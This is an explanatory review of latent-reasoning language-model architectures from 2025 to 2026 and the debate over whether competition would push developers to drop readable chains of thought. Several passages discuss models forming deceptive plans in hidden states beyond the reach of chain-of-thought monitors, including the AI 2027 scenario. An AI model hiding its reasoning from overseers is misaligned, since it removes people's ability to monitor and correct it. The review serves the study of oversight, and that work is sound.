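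### How far the alarm spread

By the end of March, Arike had compared Coconut with Huginn, a newer model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token, in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025). Arike called such designs a concerning development but wrote that it was "early to freak out". He found Coconut's scores underwhelming and thought its slow sequential training would be a bigger obstacle for difficult proofs than for school problems. Even the less cautious companies seemed to value readable reasoning, so Arike expected them to give it up only for a clear gain in performance.

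Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, also carries an internal state from token to token, but it didn't worry Arike because it updates that state with linear functions. If *f(x) = ax* and *g(x) = bx*, then *f(g(x)) = (ab)x*, so a computer can multiply *a* by *b* in advance without waiting for *g* to finish. This lets developers train Mamba in parallel, but it also means that the updates collapse into a single step and can't form a long chain of hidden reasoning. The designs that worried Arike apply more complicated functions, which generally have to run one after another.

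The most substantial objection to Arike's review came from a commenter called nostalgebraist, who questioned whether latent reasoning would reduce written reasoning at all. GPT-4 could do some things in one pass that GPT-3.5 could do only by writing out its reasoning, but people gave GPT-4 harder problems instead of having it write less. A company with a latent reasoning model could also give it harder problems, and its chain of thought might then reveal as much as before. Nostalgebraist also wanted to see comparisons at equal cost, since a company that can afford to add continuous thoughts could spend the money on a bigger ordinary model instead.

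Arike accepted that it made little sense to compare two very different models as if they had the same abilities. But if a company could choose among several designs with roughly equal abilities, Arike would still prefer the one that can do the least in a single pass, because it has less room to form a deceptive plan out of sight. Nostalgebraist's argument about how much a model writes can also be right, since a model may write a great deal and still be able to do enough without writing to hide a plan.

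The surviving posts suggest that a small group of people were reading and answering each other. Biddulph had commented on Demski's post and linked to a discussion of Kokotajlo's proposal, and Arike recommended Biddulph's summary of Coconut. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Biddulph's post had a score of 21, and its only reply was an automatic summary. By late April, at least one more post, *Reflections on Neuralese*, had treated latent reasoning as a natural next step from chains of thought.

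Outside that group, people were more often curious than alarmed. One blogger who wrote about Coconut soon after its release estimated a roughly 20% chance that o1 already used something similar. He expected leading models to adopt the technique if it improved their performance, and described the loss of readable reasoning as a trade-off. Quanta Magazine introduced the research to a general audience on 14 April 2025, suggesting that AI systems might benefit from thinking without language. Earlier that month, Kokotajlo and several co-authors had published AI 2027, a near-future scenario in which a leading company switches to neuralese.

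## Later latent reasoning designs, 2025 to mid-2026

Coconut does more computation by adding a position to the sequence for each continuous thought. Huginn, the newer model in Arike's review, instead runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Researchers call such models looped transformers or recurrent-depth models.

### Repeating layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn from eight layers in three groups. The first two layers turn tokens into hidden states, the middle four form the loop, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. If *P*, *R* and *C* stand for the three groups, *x* for the text so far and *r* for the number of loops, the model computes

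$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state, *s*₀, is random noise. Each loop receives the previous loop's state and a fresh copy of the input, *e*. The random start encourages the model to learn a loop that settles on the same result wherever it begins. With 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. In the pencil problem, an early loop might produce 408, and later loops 250 and then 50, before the model writes anything.

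During training, the team chose the number of loops at random, averaging about 32 but occasionally much higher. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight loops. After training, users can set the number of loops themselves or use a rule that stops when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction. This rule barely changed Huginn's score on a chat benchmark (5.56 with it, 5.63 without).

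The model learned to use its loops only in the third training run. In the first, the hidden states for all the tokens became identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run, with different normalisation and a lower learning rate, produced a model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on about 800 billion tokens.

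Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 42% with 32 loops, or 35% under stricter rules for answer format. Averaging the weights from late in training and using 64 loops raised the 42% to 47%. The benefit of more loops depended on the task. On a set of hard school science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the model saw only the question, but kept improving up to about 32 when it also saw 25 to 50 worked examples.

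The team also trained a twin that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 2% of GSM8K and the looped model 10%. The two models were the same size, but the looped model did far more computing per token. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on five times as many tokens, so the two training runs used roughly the same total computation. OLMo 2 solved 66% of GSM8K. It also had better training data, so the comparison doesn't settle whether loops are a good use of computing power, but it provides no evidence that they are. Huginn scored its 42% on a version of GSM8K in which worked solutions prompt the model to write out its steps, so the loops were helping a model that still reasoned in words.

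Returns from looping also diminish. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped four-layer models up to 12 times and found that accuracy followed

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where *D* is the number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats. Going from 4 layers to 8 therefore adds as much accuracy as going from 24 to 48. On basic reasoning tasks, loops did slightly better than the same depth in separate layers, by a factor of 1.19. Looping saves space in the context, because it adds no positions to the sequence, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds its full running time. Standard software also stores attention data for each layer in each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops.

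The largest public test of looping by amount of training data came in October 2025. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a team from ByteDance and several universities, trained two models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers, up to four times. After each loop, a small "exit gate" gives a probability λ of stopping there, so the probability of stopping at exactly loop *t* (before the last one) is

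$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

Ouro stops when the running total of these probabilities passes a threshold. Without a correction, the gate would learn to use all four loops every time. Later loops predict better, so the gate assigns them more probability, which gives them more of the training signal and improves them further. The team countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities. In a second stage, they trained the gate on whether another loop had reduced the error.

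The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and on most benchmarks they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. But four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so Ouro saves memory, which matters on a phone, but little or no computation when it uses all its loops. Controlled experiments suggest that the benefit of looping comes from combining facts better, not from storing more of them, since looped and ordinary models both stored roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. For hard mathematics and science questions, the team trained Ouro further on worked reasoning, so it too combined loops with a written chain of thought.

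### A better teacher for continuous thoughts

Other researchers kept Coconut's continuous thoughts and looked for a better way to train them. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's weak results in school mathematics on its staged training, in which a mistake learned at one stage can carry over into the next. CODI has a single stage. The same model works through each problem in two ways, once as a teacher that writes out the solution and once as a student that produces six continuous thoughts. Both versions then reach the words "The answer is:". Training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's by reducing

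$$L = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \left| h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

where *M* is the number of layers. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden states reflect everything it has written. The student has to reach nearly the same states without writing. (The teacher's solution leaves out the last step, because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it and its hidden states would contain little of the reasoning. When the researchers left the last step in, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.)

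On GSM8K, CODI almost closed the gap for GPT-2 but not for a newer Llama model with a billion parameters:

| Model | Written steps | CODI | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 61.6% | 55.6% | 30.9% |

Coconut had scored 34.1% with GPT-2. CODI was also nearly three times as fast as written reasoning, even though the written solutions in this test were already pared down to bare equations. When trained on solutions in full sentences, GPT-2 did slightly better with CODI than with written reasoning (35.3% against 34.8%), and Llama again did worse (49.7% against 54.1%).

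CODI's accuracy still peaked at six thoughts, as Coconut's did in tests by Shen and colleagues. CODI also still has to produce its thoughts in sequence during training. Shen and colleagues warn that the learning signal arrives only at the end and has to pass back through every thought, which could become a bigger problem on tasks that need longer chains.

### Mixed words and invented words

Coconut's method faces another difficulty in large models. Small language models often use the same table of vectors to read tokens and to choose them, so a final hidden state looks somewhat like an input. Larger models usually have separate tables, and a hidden state fed back to the bottom layer is unlike anything the model has learned to read. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, got around this by feeding back a mixture of ordinary token vectors:

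$$\tilde{e} = \sum_{k} p_k \, e(k)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives token *k*, and *e(k)* is that token's input vector. If the model gives 70% to "subtract" and 30% to "divide", the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "subtract" plus 0.3 times the vector for "divide". The model reasons in these mixtures and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Soft Thinking needs no training, so the team could try it on much larger models than Coconut's. Long runs of mixtures can make a model repeat itself, so Soft Thinking stops the reasoning once the model has been confident for several steps in a row.

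With QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the average score on four mathematics and science tests rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and correct solutions used 11.6% fewer tokens. About two thirds of the gain came from the AIME mathematics exam, where the model answered roughly two more of the 30 questions correctly.

Three months later, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested the method on eight benchmarks with the earlier team's software. It did worse than ordinary written reasoning on all three models, and did better only after they added random noise to the mixtures.

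| Model (32 billion parameters) | Written reasoning | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Wu and colleagues found that a model given a mixture of tokens usually follows the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues had argued that a mixture lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once, much as Hao and colleagues had argued for continuous thoughts. Across nearly a million reasoning steps, Wu and colleagues compared the model's prediction after the full mixture with its prediction after the most likely token alone, and the two were almost identical. They also gave the model mixtures of 60% of one token and 40% of another, and examined the provisional prediction at each layer. Both options were present in the first few layers, but the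 40% option then faded and the 60% option took over. Plain Soft Thinking therefore behaves like a model that always picks the most likely word, which tends to produce dull and repetitive reasoning.

Their criticism of parallel search is more convincing than their repaired version of the method. With the added noise, Soft Thinking beat written reasoning by about one point at most, and the researchers chose the noise setting after trying seven.

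The noise may matter more for training. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same problem, but Coconut produces the same continuous thoughts every time for a given question. Noisy mixtures vary between attempts, and the probability of each variation can be calculated. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) used such mixtures to train Soft Thinking with reinforcement learning, but still found that reasoning could degrade or become repetitive when the mixtures were too unfamiliar.

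In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) at IBM went back to single tokens, but used invented ones with no ordinary meaning. Their method, abstract chain of thought, adds 64 of these tokens to a model's vocabulary. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them, such as "C AE F A BB D", before answering.

The invented tokens start out as random vectors, so the model has to learn a use for them. It first trains on sequences containing a question, a written solution, a string of invented tokens and the answer. The invented tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the invented tokens. The model then learns to produce those tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the strings that lead to good answers. Reinforcement learning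 without the earlier rounds left the model no better than before.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with invented tokens and generated an average of 144 tokens. After similar training with written reasoning, it scored 92.6% and generated an average of 1,671. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered the score by almost eight points. The version with invented tokens did slightly better than the version trained with written reasoning on two tests outside mathematics, one of general instructions and one of questions that combine several facts.

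The scores on AIME 2025, the hardest test, were similar, at 24.4% against 25.6%, but the model with invented tokens still wrote mostly ordinary text. It generated an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could have been invented. Both scores are low because Ramji and colleagues had switched off the mode in which Qwen3 writes long chains of thought. QwQ-32B, a larger model that does write long chains, scored 67.5% on the same exam in tests by Wu and colleagues.

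### Feeding back the token and the hidden state

The designs described so far either replace words or add loops between them. In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, proposed that a model should write normally and pass its hidden state along as well. At each step, the model combines the token it has just written with the top-layer hidden state that produced it:

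$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here *e* is the token's vector, *h* is the hidden state from the previous step, and the two *W*s are learned tables of numbers. The function σ turns the token's vector into values between 0 and 1, which control how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. Running the model takes less than 1% more computation per token.

Training such a model exactly would be as slow as training Coconut, so Wang and colleagues found an approximation. They first process the whole text in parallel, as in ordinary training. They then shift every top-layer hidden state one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and process the whole text again. After *k* passes, a hidden state can influence inputs up to *k* − 1 positions later. The hidden states almost stopped changing after three passes, even though a text can be a thousand tokens long,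 and the team doesn't know why so few passes are enough.

The first 75% of training used the ordinary single pass, the next 22% used two passes and the last 3% used three, which raised total compute by 28%. With the three-pass stage, the model stayed stable through a thousand passes, but without it the model became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training.

The largest models in the paper have a billion parameters. After further training to follow instructions, they compared as follows (the last two tests are of programming, and count a problem as solved if one of three attempts works):

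| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.7% | 41.9% |

The full-bandwidth model came close to an ordinary model that took about twice as much compute to train, and beat it on both mathematics tests. To get these scores, the full-bandwidth model processed the question a second time before it started to answer. With feedback switched off, the same model scored 67.9% on GSM8K, so the feedback accounts for the whole gain on that test. On HumanEval, more than half of the gain remained with feedback off, so that part must have come from the extra training passes.

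Before the instruction training, the model also tended to write shorter solutions when it used the feedback, which is consistent with it carrying some intermediate results in the hidden state. The effect weakened after the team trained the model on solutions from models without this feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that training the model on its own attempts might keep its solutions short, but they didn't test this. One drawback they list is that their method makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and they propose tools that read the hidden states directly.

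### What reaches the next token

A design matters for safety if it lets a late hidden state return to the early layers without becoming a word, because hidden reasoning can then continue from one token to the next. Developers care whether they can still train on all positions in parallel.

| Design | Does a late hidden state return to the early layers? | Is training parallel across positions? |
|---|---|---|
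| Coconut, CODI | Yes, in place of a token | No, one pass per thought |
| Looped transformer (Huginn, Ouro) | Within a token, but normally not between tokens | Yes |
| Soft Thinking | Only as a mixture of known tokens | Needs no training |
| Abstract chain of thought | No, but the tokens have no readable meaning | Yes, apart from reinforcement learning |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Yes, along with a token | Yes, with a few extra passes |

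Huginn normally starts each token's loop from noise, but it has an option to start from the previous token's final state instead. This option saved one or two loops per token on average, even though the team had never trained the model to use it. A small change to the software that runs a looped model can therefore make the model carry hidden state between tokens.

Until 2026, designs that carried a full hidden state forward were slow to train, and those that trained quickly had to put their results into tokens. The full-bandwidth transformer largely removes that trade-off, at least for a model with a billion parameters. The model in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) also passes hidden states forward at every layer and trains in parallel, and Wang and colleagues cite several other 2026 projects with similar designs.

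Wang and colleagues did not test the method with reinforcement learning. A full-bandwidth model can record its hidden states while it makes an attempt, but developers often train on attempts that a slightly different version of the model produced, so they would have to reconstruct the hidden states. In a check on only four solutions, three parallel passes reconstructed them well enough to give the same next token 99.9% of the time.

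### The gap with written reasoning in August 2026

Latent reasoning had caught up with written reasoning only where the written reasoning was short or weak. CODI matched written reasoning on school arithmetic with a model from 2019 but fell six points behind with a more capable one. Abstract chain of thought came within two points on competition mathematics, but the model it was compared with wasn't using its full ability to reason in writing. On the hardest exam, it still generated thousands of ordinary tokens. None of these designs had replaced the long chains of thought that made models like o1 good at difficult problems.

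The more promising results came from designs that kept the chain of thought and added hidden computation to it. These results fit nostalgebraist's doubt that latent reasoning would reduce written reasoning. But the evidence came from small looped and full-bandwidth models, with between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters, and only the full-bandwidth paper showed a clear advantage after accounting for the extra resources needed for training. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (Liu et al., 2026), however, described a related method as practical for the largest models. The method lengthens the sequence to make room for more hidden computation, and its gains grew as the sequence got longer.

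A company deciding whether to adopt one of these designs would have had good reason to run its own larger tests, but no public result showed what those tests would find. A month later, people raised that question about OpenAI's Astra.

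## The 2025 debate over whether competition would force a switch

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, places the switch in March 2027. That month, thousands of automated AI researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find a way to add "neuralese recurrence and memory" to a model's written scratchpad. The resulting model, Agent-3, passes vectors from its late layers back to its early ones and stores its long-term memory as vectors, where older systems kept notes in text. OpenBrain's staff can no longer read what the model is thinking, so they have to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools.

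In the scenario, OpenBrain adopts neuralese a month after Chinese spies steal its previous model. It does so because the model works better, not reluctantly to keep up with a rival, so the prediction depends mainly on whether latent reasoning improves performance.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors believed that no leading company had made the change by April 2025. Their guess was that the gain was too small to justify slower training. They expected the balance to look much better by April 2027, because researchers would find better techniques and companies would spend more of their budgets on post-training. (Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning.)

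Later in 2025, Arike published *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a collection of arguments he had heard, six for a switch and seven against. He ended without a confident opinion. Some of the arguments were little more than analogies. Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but most people do think in words and make notes. Arike also cited a study in which people with impaired inner speech showed no matching loss of attention or planning, but warned that it covered only 11 patients. We can't learn much about language models from any of this. The arguments about information, training costs and money are easier to check.

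### How much a token leaves out

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens picks one of them at each step. That choice can carry at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

which is almost 4,000 times as much. *AI 2027* uses a similar calculation to argue that neuralese could transmit over 1,000 times more information. Arike, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, added that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use such vectors turned out to be tokens for "mouth noises".

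Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 are equally likely. If a model gives 90% to one token and splits the rest equally among ten others, its choice carries about 0.8 bits on average. A hidden state could carry 65,536 bits only if even the last digit of every number held information that later layers could read. Wang and colleagues add small random noise to the hidden state when training their full-bandwidth transformer, to keep small errors from building up over long answers. Their model therefore can't rely on the finest digits, but it still benefits from the feedback.

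The comparison also leaves out attention. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has processed and can look them up when processing later tokens. In the discussion of Arike's earlier review, nostalgebraist argued that this lets a model "write out a haystack and then find the needle in it". But the model can't send a result from its late layers back to its early layers without writing it out as a token.

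An ordinary transformer loses no information when it discards its final hidden state, because running the same text through the same weights would produce that state again. It does lose the work of computing the state, so an early layer can use the result only if the model writes it out or computes it again.

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment in which some models failed two-step questions because they worked out the first step in too late a layer to complete the second. When researchers moved the late result into an earlier layer, they corrected up to 66% of these failures.

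But the benefit of a wider channel is nowhere near 4,000-fold. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let every layer read the deeper results from the previous token. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.38 times as much text. Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer both feed back the final hidden state, but a state from slightly lower in the stack worked better in both models they tested. Their explanation is that the final state specialises in choosing the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway.

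Experiments support the existence of the bottleneck and show a benefit from widening it, but the claim of a thousandfold advantage is based only on storage capacity.

### Training one token at a time

The main objection in 2025 was that recurrence makes training slow. Coconut needs a separate pass for each continuous thought. *AI 2027* described the same problem in pretraining, where processing each token would require a vector from the one before. Exact training on an 8,000-token text would take 8,000 sequential passes, while an ordinary transformer needs one.

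The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but chips built to process thousands of tokens together would handle them one at a time. A developer could keep the chips busy by training on many more texts at once. Beyond a certain number, though, extra texts in the same training step teach the model very little. Arike pointed out that developers rarely continue a training run for more than six months, which limits the number of steps. Six months allows about 1.6 million steps at ten seconds each, or half as many at twenty seconds each.

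This was the best-supported argument against a switch, and it follows from how the computation works. By the end of 2026 it was much weaker, because researchers had found several ways to approximate the feedback without going through the text token by token. Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model two or three times, and Xiong and colleagues do much the same. Tirosh and colleagues fill in the missing states in advance with next-token probabilities from a second, already trained model. When their own model later generates text, it feeds back its own probabilities.

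Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, went further and added feedback to a finished model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Their design passes a second stream of vectors from each token to the next and leaves the ordinary stream unchanged. Each layer learns how much of the second stream to read, starting from zero, so at first the altered model behaves exactly like the original. The change adds 2,752 parameters to the model's 4.2 billion.

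| Design | How training avoids going token by token | Extra cost of training | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two or three passes, late in training | 28–50% | 1 billion parameters |
| Tirosh and colleagues | A second model supplies the states | Running the second model, plus extra passes in the last tenth of training | 1 billion |
| Xiong and colleagues | Two passes | One extra pass for the last quarter of training | 4 billion |
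| Cai and colleagues | Six passes | Each token of added training costs 2.9 times as much | 4.2 billion |

Nostalgebraist had asked in March 2025 whether latent reasoning would still look good when compared at equal computing power. Cai and colleagues partly answered this. With feedback, their model trained on half a billion tokens of worked reasoning scored 3.6 percentage points higher on competition mathematics than an ordinary version trained on two billion, even though the ordinary version had used 1.4 times as much computing power in that stage. On a broader set of tests, the two were level when given equal computing power. The models in Tirosh and colleagues' experiments also matched or beat ordinary transformers that had used the same computing power. Neither result shows whether a company would have done better to spend the money on a larger ordinary model.

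The approximations bring a new risk that training scores will mislead, because a model trained with a few parallel passes has to work token by token when someone uses it. Cai and colleagues compared eight training recipes. The recipe with the lowest prediction error, the measure researchers normally use to choose between recipes, produced a model that was no more accurate at solving problems than an ordinary one. A company could therefore spend heavily on a training run that looked successful but did not produce a better model.

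The 2025 objection is therefore out of date for small models. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model as large as the ones leading companies sell.

### More spending on reinforcement learning

Some people expected neuralese to become more attractive as the reinforcement learning stage of training grew, because a model already writes its attempts one token at a time during that stage, so hidden feedback adds little delay. Arike estimated that companies had until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. The 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that xAI had used equal amounts for the two.

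Some arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that feedback makes pretraining ten times as expensive and leaves post-training unchanged. If *P* and *R* are the amounts an ordinary model needs for the two stages, the total bill grows by a factor of

$$\frac{10P + R}{P + R}$$

The factor is 9.9 when *P* is 100 times as large as *R*, and 5.5 when they are equal, which is still far too high for most purposes. Growth in reinforcement learning could make a switch worthwhile only if developers also made feedback require little compute in pretraining, or left it out of pretraining and added it afterwards. Arike mentioned the second option in 2025, and Cai and colleagues have since shown that it can work.

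Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to hidden states. Coconut's continuous thoughts come out the same on every attempt, so there are no alternative thoughts for training to make more likely. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) concludes that the standard reinforcement learning method is undefined for these steps.

A model that keeps writing tokens avoids that problem but runs into another. After the model has produced an attempt, the training program calculates the probability of every token in it, normally all at once. With feedback, each probability also depends on the previous hidden state:

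$$\log \pi(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the question, the *y*s are the tokens of the attempt, *h* is the hidden state and π is the probability the model assigns. If the program only approximates the hidden states, it scores a slightly different model from the one that made the attempt. When Cai and colleagues approximated the states with three parallel passes, accuracy rose for 100 steps and then fell from 76% to 13% within another 50.

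Saving and reusing the hidden states from each attempt made training work. The model with feedback stayed ahead on competition mathematics, but its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 4.2. The saved states are exact only if the attempts come from the current version of the model, and developers often use attempts from slightly older versions.

Spending on reinforcement learning did grow, although the Grok 4 figure was inferred from an announcement. The idea that this growth favoured neuralese was a conjecture, and experiments since then have made it look less straightforward. Arike returned to the idea in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) and asked whether the spending had now crossed the threshold, but he had no figures to settle the question.

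### The advantages of words

Several arguments against a switch concern what developers would give up. Arike credits one to James Chua, who argued that natural language is a "sweet spot" for models. The text they learn from contains an enormous number of examples of people reasoning step by step in words, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. A model also has to produce emails, essays and code for people to use. If it reasoned using concepts far removed from human ones, it would have to translate them, and if its concepts were close to human ones, it would gain less from reasoning without words.

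Some experimental evidence supports this. Cai and colleagues tried adding two earlier feedback designs to the same finished model, and neither produced more than 40% of the improvement in prediction that their own design produced. They suspect that the bottom layer of a trained model is adapted to receive a token, and that a hidden state added there interferes with it. Their second stream avoids this interference because it does not change the token. The advantage of text is therefore a good reason to keep the written chain of thought, but a much weaker reason not to add a hidden channel beside it.

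Readable reasoning also has commercial uses. Developers read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and users can read it to improve their prompts. OpenAI trains models on written reasoning about its safety rules. One reader of Arike's post suggested letting a model insert a remark such as "Ah I made a mistake" into its own chain of thought and continue from there, then training on the edited version if the answer improves. It is hard to see how anyone could do this with vectors, though Arike thought a model might eventually learn to reflect on those too. He came to see the use of written reasoning to diagnose a model's weaknesses as one of the stronger arguments against a switch.

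None of these people quantified the value of readable reasoning, so it is hard to weigh against a gain in performance. Customers may not insist on it. OpenAI sold o1 while hiding the raw chain of thought and showing a summary instead, and a company with a latent reasoning model could also offer summaries. The benefit to the company's own engineers seems harder to replace.

### Cheaper answers and pressure on rivals

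Latent reasoning could also make answers cheaper by shortening them. Fortune (2026), writing about repeated layers, described this kind of saving as valuable "at a time when many businesses are complaining" about the cost of the most advanced models. Repeating layers increases the computation for each token, so it saves money only if the model writes fewer tokens or a smaller model can do the work of a larger one.

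Passing a hidden state along takes much less computation. Xiong and colleagues put the extra arithmetic at about 1.1% per token, so even slightly shorter answers ought to save money. In practice, slower generation may cancel the saving. With feedback, Cai and colleagues' model wrote solutions 9% to 16% shorter, but their software generated tokens at only 66% to 86% of the usual rate, so an answer took somewhere between 2% less time and 38% more. Better software might close that gap, but in November 2026 the case for this design was that it got more answers right, and it didn't yet make them cheaper.

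How much pressure competition creates depends on the size of the gain from latent reasoning. If it cuts one company's costs by 2%, competitors can keep their models readable, but if it halves those costs or solves problems that nobody else can, competitors will lose customers and come under pressure to follow. One commenter on Arike's post thought that every company would adopt neuralese if it made models meaningfully more capable, as soon as the immediate problems with the models' behaviour were under control. The commenter cited Anthropic, which was founded on concerns about safety but was still building models at the frontier.

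Arike largely agreed. He doubted that companies would keep using readable reasoning for long if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable, although public support for readable reasoning from researchers at several companies gave him some hope. Another reader objected that the post treated the switch as something to forecast when people should be trying to prevent it. This reader personally estimated the chance of failing to align advanced AI at 40–60%, rising to 60–80% without readable reasoning, and thought avoiding that increase justified a real loss of capability.

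No company in 2025 abandoned readable reasoning because a competitor had, so nobody could measure the competitive pressure directly. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that each company would have to outdo the last. In looped transformers, the number of loops fell as models got larger, from an average of 32 in Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, to two in Loopie, a 2026 model with 20 billion. Arike took this comparison from a summary that an AI model wrote for him, and said he hadn't read most of the papers. If the trend holds for larger models, a company wouldn't gain much by continuing to add loops.

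### Would hidden steps replace written ones?

Nostalgebraist argued in March 2025 that even if companies adopted latent reasoning, their models might write as much as before, because people might use the extra ability on harder problems. He also argued that text would remain useful because a chain of thought can grow with the problem, while a hidden state has a fixed size.

By the earlier arithmetic, a vector with room for 65,536 bits can hold no more than a text of about 4,000 tokens at 16.6 bits each, and probably much less. Reasoning models often write more than that. If a model has to compare thousands of intermediate results at the end of a problem, a single vector will run out of space, but text can keep growing and attention can search all of it. Nostalgebraist called his argument "hand-wavey", and it applies to a model that has only the vector to rely on. The full-bandwidth transformer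 also keeps the stored results for every earlier token, so it can use those as well as the vector.

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argued in 2026 that repeating layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It may let a model solve a problem with fewer written steps, but so does making the model larger, and developers have been doing that for years. On this view, latent reasoning continues an existing trend.

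The experiments by Cai and colleagues are the best evidence so far, and they offer some support to both sides. When the model trained on ordinary written solutions, its accuracy improved and its solutions were up to 16% shorter, which suggests that hidden reasoning added to the written reasoning rather than replacing it. The researchers then trained a version on solutions in which meaningless filler had replaced part of the reasoning. With no readable reasoning, this version solved 21% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The improvement vanished when they set the hidden stream to zero, and an ordinary model trained in the same way gained nothing from the filler.

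So the same architecture can do either, depending on how developers train it. Hidden reasoning was still a poor substitute for written reasoning in this test. Ordinary models of this size solve over 90% of the same problems when they write out their steps, so a developer who wanted the best performance would have kept the written steps.

Cai and colleagues counted tokens but didn't examine which steps had disappeared, so the missing 9% to 16% could be routine arithmetic or something a safety monitor would need.

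### *AI 2027* and the situation in December 2026

Forecasters were divided at the end of 2025. On one prediction market, the chance that early transformative AI would reason mainly in text stood at 47%, and Arike was slightly more optimistic. The market used a generous definition, under which a model still counted as reasoning in text if it performed up to 100,000 sequential operations between readable tokens. A forward pass of a large open model took about 470 such operations. Another market's forecast for the first public release of a model with neuralese recurrence was October 2027.

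*My AI Predictions for 2027* disagreed with Kokotajlo and his co-authors, predicting that language models would still use a written chain of thought. It also predicted broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau. By December 2026 there was no plateau, and models had become far more capable while still writing out their reasoning. That counts against the strongest version of the information argument, in which the limited information text can carry would soon hold models back.

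In *AI 2027*, automated researchers make the breakthrough in March 2027, which was still three months away. Research had moved in the direction described, and faster than the scenario had predicted. By August 2026, Wang and colleagues had a working version of the same basic idea in a model with a billion parameters. It added a hidden channel to the written scratchpad, as *AI 2027* had predicted.

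On 25 October 2026, ByteDance's research group published *Recycler*, a design that feeds the previous token's hidden state into the next step alongside the token itself. The group used it at every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and reported that it beat models with two to three times as many parameters. This is the closest public match to Agent-3, although ByteDance presented it as research, not as a product. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini instead runs its middle layers three times for each token. OpenAI's Astra reportedly repeats layers as well, but Arike interpreted the reports to mean that it carries no extra hidden state from one token to the next.

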